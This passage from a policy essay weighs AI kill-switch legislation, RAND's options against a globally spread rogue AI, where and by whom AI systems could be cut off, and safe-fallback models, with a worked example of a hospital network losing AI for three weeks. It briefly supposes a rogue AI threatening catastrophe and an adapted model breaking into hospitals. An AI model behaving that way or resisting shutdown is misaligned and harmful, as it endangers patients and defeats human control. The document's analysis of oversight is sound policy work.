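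The bill's biggest gap concerns how a model would be restarted. An order would have no expiry date, and the bill contains no test that a company could pass to restart its model. Gas crews in Kobe, by contrast, knew what they had to check before opening a customer's valve. The company would have to persuade the secretary or win in court, and hospitals waiting for the model would have no formal role in either process.

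### A switch that companies control

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build a kill switch into it, but companies would control the switch. Kennedy tried to speed the bill through the Senate on 16 September, but one senator's objection stopped it. Eight days later, Representative Tom Kean introduced a bill of the same name in the House, according to Targeted News Service.

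Under this approach, no official could switch off AI for political reasons. A company also knows its own customers and could presumably decide when to restart. But it might not use the switch. Anthropic would presumably have kept Fable 5 on sale in June if the decision had been left to it. Whether that would have been better depends on who was right about the danger, which a company with revenue at stake can't judge neutrally.

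Some companies want shutdown to happen without a human decision. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". A program can act in seconds, which may be necessary if an AI agent is attacking other computers. It could also cut off a hospital before anyone checked what the hospital was using the model for, so the hospital's fallback would have to start just as fast.

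California has not chosen between these approaches. On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a bill containing a kill switch two years earlier, told two state agencies to recommend by 16 November how the law could require one (Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order did not itself require a kill switch (CBS News (2026), in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*), so it set no trigger, exemptions or restart rule.

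California is also considering whether to place independent inspectors inside AI companies to check their safety plans and tests, according to *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026). One of the two agencies is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also plans for earthquakes and wildfires, so it is well placed to ask what hospitals and water companies would do while a model was off. However, the published questions are mostly about whether AI companies can stop their models.

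### The last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines what a government might do if a dangerous AI had spread around the world and threatened an imminent catastrophe. It covers three options that one country could in principle carry out quickly and alone: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools.

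A pulse of this kind usually comes from a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere, which can damage power grids and electronic equipment over a very large area. Hospitals would lose their electricity and perhaps some generators, as well as their AI. A government couldn't exempt a hospital within range or end the outage by reversing its decision. Engineers would have to repair the grid, as they did in Puerto Rico, but with more of their own equipment broken.

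A global internet shutdown would at least be reversible. But Iran's long shutdown was bearable partly because shops and schools could use a domestic network, and a shutdown meant to stop an AI from communicating might have to cut off such networks too. Of these options, only specialised AI tools might leave other services running, if they worked.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What it would leave running | Who decides |
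|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Scher's halt | work on the most advanced AI | less advanced AI, depending on the agreement | governments jointly |
| Sanders–Casar bill | superintelligence and advanced development | existing models, unless they count as precursors | Congress |
| AI Kill Switch Act | particular models from the largest companies | other companies' models | the homeland security secretary |
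| AI Emergency Button Act | whichever model a company turns off | everything else | the company |
| California's order | nothing yet | everything | lawmakers, if they act on the advice |
| Electromagnetic pulse | electricity and electronics over a wide area | services outside the area | a government acting alone |

### From one account to a whole building

Most proposals for an AI kill switch don't specify what it would disconnect. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists three places where someone could intervene: the software, the network and the physical equipment. Each has its own owner, who may not be the company that made the AI. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) puts the possible responses in order, with cutting grid power last because it is the costliest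 and least precise.

| What someone cuts off | Who can do it | Who loses service |
|---|---|---|
| One account | the AI company | one customer |
| One ability, such as writing code | the AI company | everyone who used the model for that |
| One model | the AI company, and cloud companies that sell it | all the model's users |
| A data centre's servers | the data centre's operator | everyone whose software or records are on them |
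| A data centre's network links | several network companies | everyone who needs to reach the data centre |
| A data centre's grid connection | the electricity company or grid operator | everyone using the data centre, once backup power runs out |

Broader shutdowns cause more collateral damage because different users share the same equipment. In a hypothetical building where a suspect model runs on 2% of the servers, cutting off the whole building would stop 49 other servers for each one running the model. Some of those other servers might hold patient records or process payments, and their owners may have nothing to do with AI.

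How much equipment somebody disconnects matters more than what kind it is. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a network company can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or all of them. They recommend looking for the least disruptive measure that would end the incident. Finding it requires information, including where the trouble is coming from and whom to call. Officials who don't know which servers are running a model may have to disconnect far more than they would like, so a good register of where models run would reduce the harm to everyone else.

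### Why officials can't simply cut the power

Colgan and colleagues concluded that, under current US law, neither federal nor state officials could quickly stop an AI system by cutting off its electricity. Their analysis assumes a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that people can identify. They suggest that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation.

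In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses an advanced model, adapts it for cyber operations, and runs it on leased machines in a data centre. The adapted model starts breaking into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including hospitals. The company that made the original model does not control the adapted version, so it cannot turn that version off.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not help here either. The mid-sized firm probably earns less than $500 million a year from the system, so the secretary could not send it an order unless officials had changed the definition. The original developer may be large enough, but it doesn't run the machines, so someone would have to persuade the data centre's operator to act. If the operator refused, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option would be to go to court, which takes time. An order to cut the network links would have to reach many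 private companies, under laws that are unsuited to the purpose, untested, or both.

Cutting the grid connection would also leave backup power running, which kept data centres going in two recent events that Colgan and colleagues cite. If a data centre has fuel for 48 hours (again an invented figure), a two-day cut in grid power wouldn't shut down anything inside it. Officials would have to make the operator turn off its generators too. But an operator willing to do that could turn off the right servers instead and leave the rest running. Cutting grid power is therefore least useful when the operator won't cooperate, which is the main case in which officials would need it.

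Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the places that could run it are smaller, more numerous and harder to find. A pause on training would therefore be easier to enforce than a shutdown, because inspectors could concentrate on a limited number of very large sites.

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The June withdrawal took less than five hours, but Anthropic obeyed, and the cloud companies could remove the models without affecting other customers' software.

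### Safe fallback

A proposal known as safe fallback is meant to protect the services people need. Regulators would require AI providers to keep a weaker, trusted model ready for important customers, along with a tested plan for switching to it. If no AI was safe enough, the customer would need a way to work without AI. This would be similar to the requirement that many hospitals keep backup generators.

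Suppose an AI company learns that its newest model may be helping attackers, and a hospital uses the same model to watch for break-ins. The switch might go as follows:

1. The company warns the hospital and sends its requests to an older model.
2. Software changes the wording of the instructions to suit the older model.
3. The hospital calls in human security staff to check the older model's work.
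4. The company investigates the new model, fixes it if possible, and restores it only after tests.

The main argument for making this compulsory is that AI companies have too little reason to pay for a good way of stopping, because they earn money from normal operation but would bear only part of the losses from a catastrophe. Anthropic had an older model available in June, but no law required it to keep one.

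A trusted older model is hard to define. It may share a flaw with the newer one, especially if the same company trained both in a similar way, and it may be easier to jailbreak. Switching back would also take time if the company had moved most of its computers to the new model, because it would have to load the old one for millions of users. It might have to serve hospitals before students, which would require a priority list.

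The AI Kill Switch Act comes close to this idea where it mentions backup systems and earlier versions. A stronger act would let companies sell AI to critical services, such as hospitals, only if there is a fallback, and would require the company and the hospital to practise switching to it together.

### A hospital network without AI for three weeks

A hypothetical hospital network normally treats 1,000 patients a day and uses AI models to write notes, arrange appointments and sort scans. If the government took the models away for 21 days, the effect would depend on whether the network had no fallback, trained staff who could do the work by hand, or an older model ready to take over.

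| Share of normal treatment | No fallback | Manual work | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Days 2 to 7 | 30% | 70% | 95% |
| Days 8 to 14 | 40% | 75% | 95% |
| Days 15 to 21 | 50% | 65% | 95% |
| Resilience loss (percent-days) | 1,260 | 630 | 150 |
| Treatments postponed | 12,600 | 6,300 | 1,500 |

One percent-day is ten patients. With no fallback, the staff slowly improvise, as Irish hospitals did, and the loss is (7 × 70) + (7 × 60) + (7 × 50) = 1,260 percent-days. Trained staff start much better and improve in the second week but are tired by the third, so the loss is (7 × 30) + (7 × 25) + (7 × 35) = 630. With the older model, the loss is large on the first day and small each day after that, for a total of 50 + (20 × 5) = 150.

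If the network can treat 50 extra patients a day once the AI is back, clearing the backlog would take 252 days with no fallback, 126 days if staff had worked manually and 30 days if they had used the older model.

The older model helps much less if nobody has tested the changeover. Suppose technicians need a week to connect it, and the network does only 40% of its normal work until they finish. The loss is then (7 × 60) + (14 × 5) = 490. If trained staff work by hand during that week, the loss falls to 280. Having two fallbacks can therefore make the failure of one much less damaging.

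The example leaves out how urgent each patient is. If 300 of the 1,000 daily patients can't wait, a network at 30% capacity could in theory treat all of them by cancelling everyone else, if staff could identify them. The figures without a fallback also apply to a hospital that relies on AI much more than most did in 2026, when doctors could still write their own notes.

Under a pause, the same network would lose nothing at first, and its losses would grow slowly as it missed improvements from new models. Under a rollback to an older model, it would lose 150 percent-days if the hospital had prepared for the change. Under an emergency shutdown of all such models, it would lose 630 or 1,260 percent-days, depending on the staff.

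If officials cut off the whole data centre, the network might also lose its patient records, and manual work would then go worse than the table suggests. The dependence argument is therefore weak against a pause but strong against a broad shutdown without fallbacks. The proposals between these two depend largely on preparations that current law does not require.

### Who could misuse the switch, and other objections

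Senator Rand Paul, who blocked Kennedy's bill, thought it covered too much. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy replied that another study could mean more delay. The thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act partly address Paul's concern, since a small company with a prescription checker would not meet them. But if the checker ran on a large company's model, an order against that model would still stop the checker.

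Klaassen and Frazier object that it is dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Vague powers are easy to misuse, as Iran's internet shutdowns showed, and an American government could use an AI shutdown to punish a company it disliked. The AI Kill Switch Act offers some protection, because the secretary would have to report each order to Congress and a court could review it. However, the official who issued the order would also decide the first appeal, and the appeal would fail if that official did nothing.

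The switch might also be dangerous in itself, as the Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues. A criminal who learned to send false shutdown orders could disable every hospital that used a model, and the more those hospitals relied on it, the more attractive the target would be. Requiring two organisations to approve each order would make this harder, but would also slow a genuine shutdown. A tested fallback would limit the damage from both false and genuine orders.

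Supporters reply that doing without a switch is riskier. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argues in a statement that no law now guarantees that the most powerful AI companies can shut down their own systems. The statement also quotes Mark Beall, who leads the AI Policy Network, as saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Beall expects companies with good controls to win customers in riskier markets. He may be right, but if hospitals buy more AI because it has a kill switch, using the switch will disrupt them more, so the law would also need to require fallbacks.

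The hardest objection to exempting hospitals, banks and power companies from a shutdown is that the model would keep running in the places where it could do the most harm. Such an exemption makes sense when the danger comes from untrustworthy users, as American officials believed it did in June, but much less sense when it comes from the model itself.

In that case, officials could keep the hospital's service going without giving it access to the withdrawn model. Osaka Gas did something similar after the 1995 Kobe earthquake, when it kept the mains closed and gave most of its priority sites another fuel. A hospital could get priority for the older model, extra clerks and technicians. This would not be enough for users who have no adequate substitute for the withdrawn model, such as security teams facing attackers who still have an equally powerful model. For those users, the government would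 have to decide whether losing the model was more dangerous than keeping it on.
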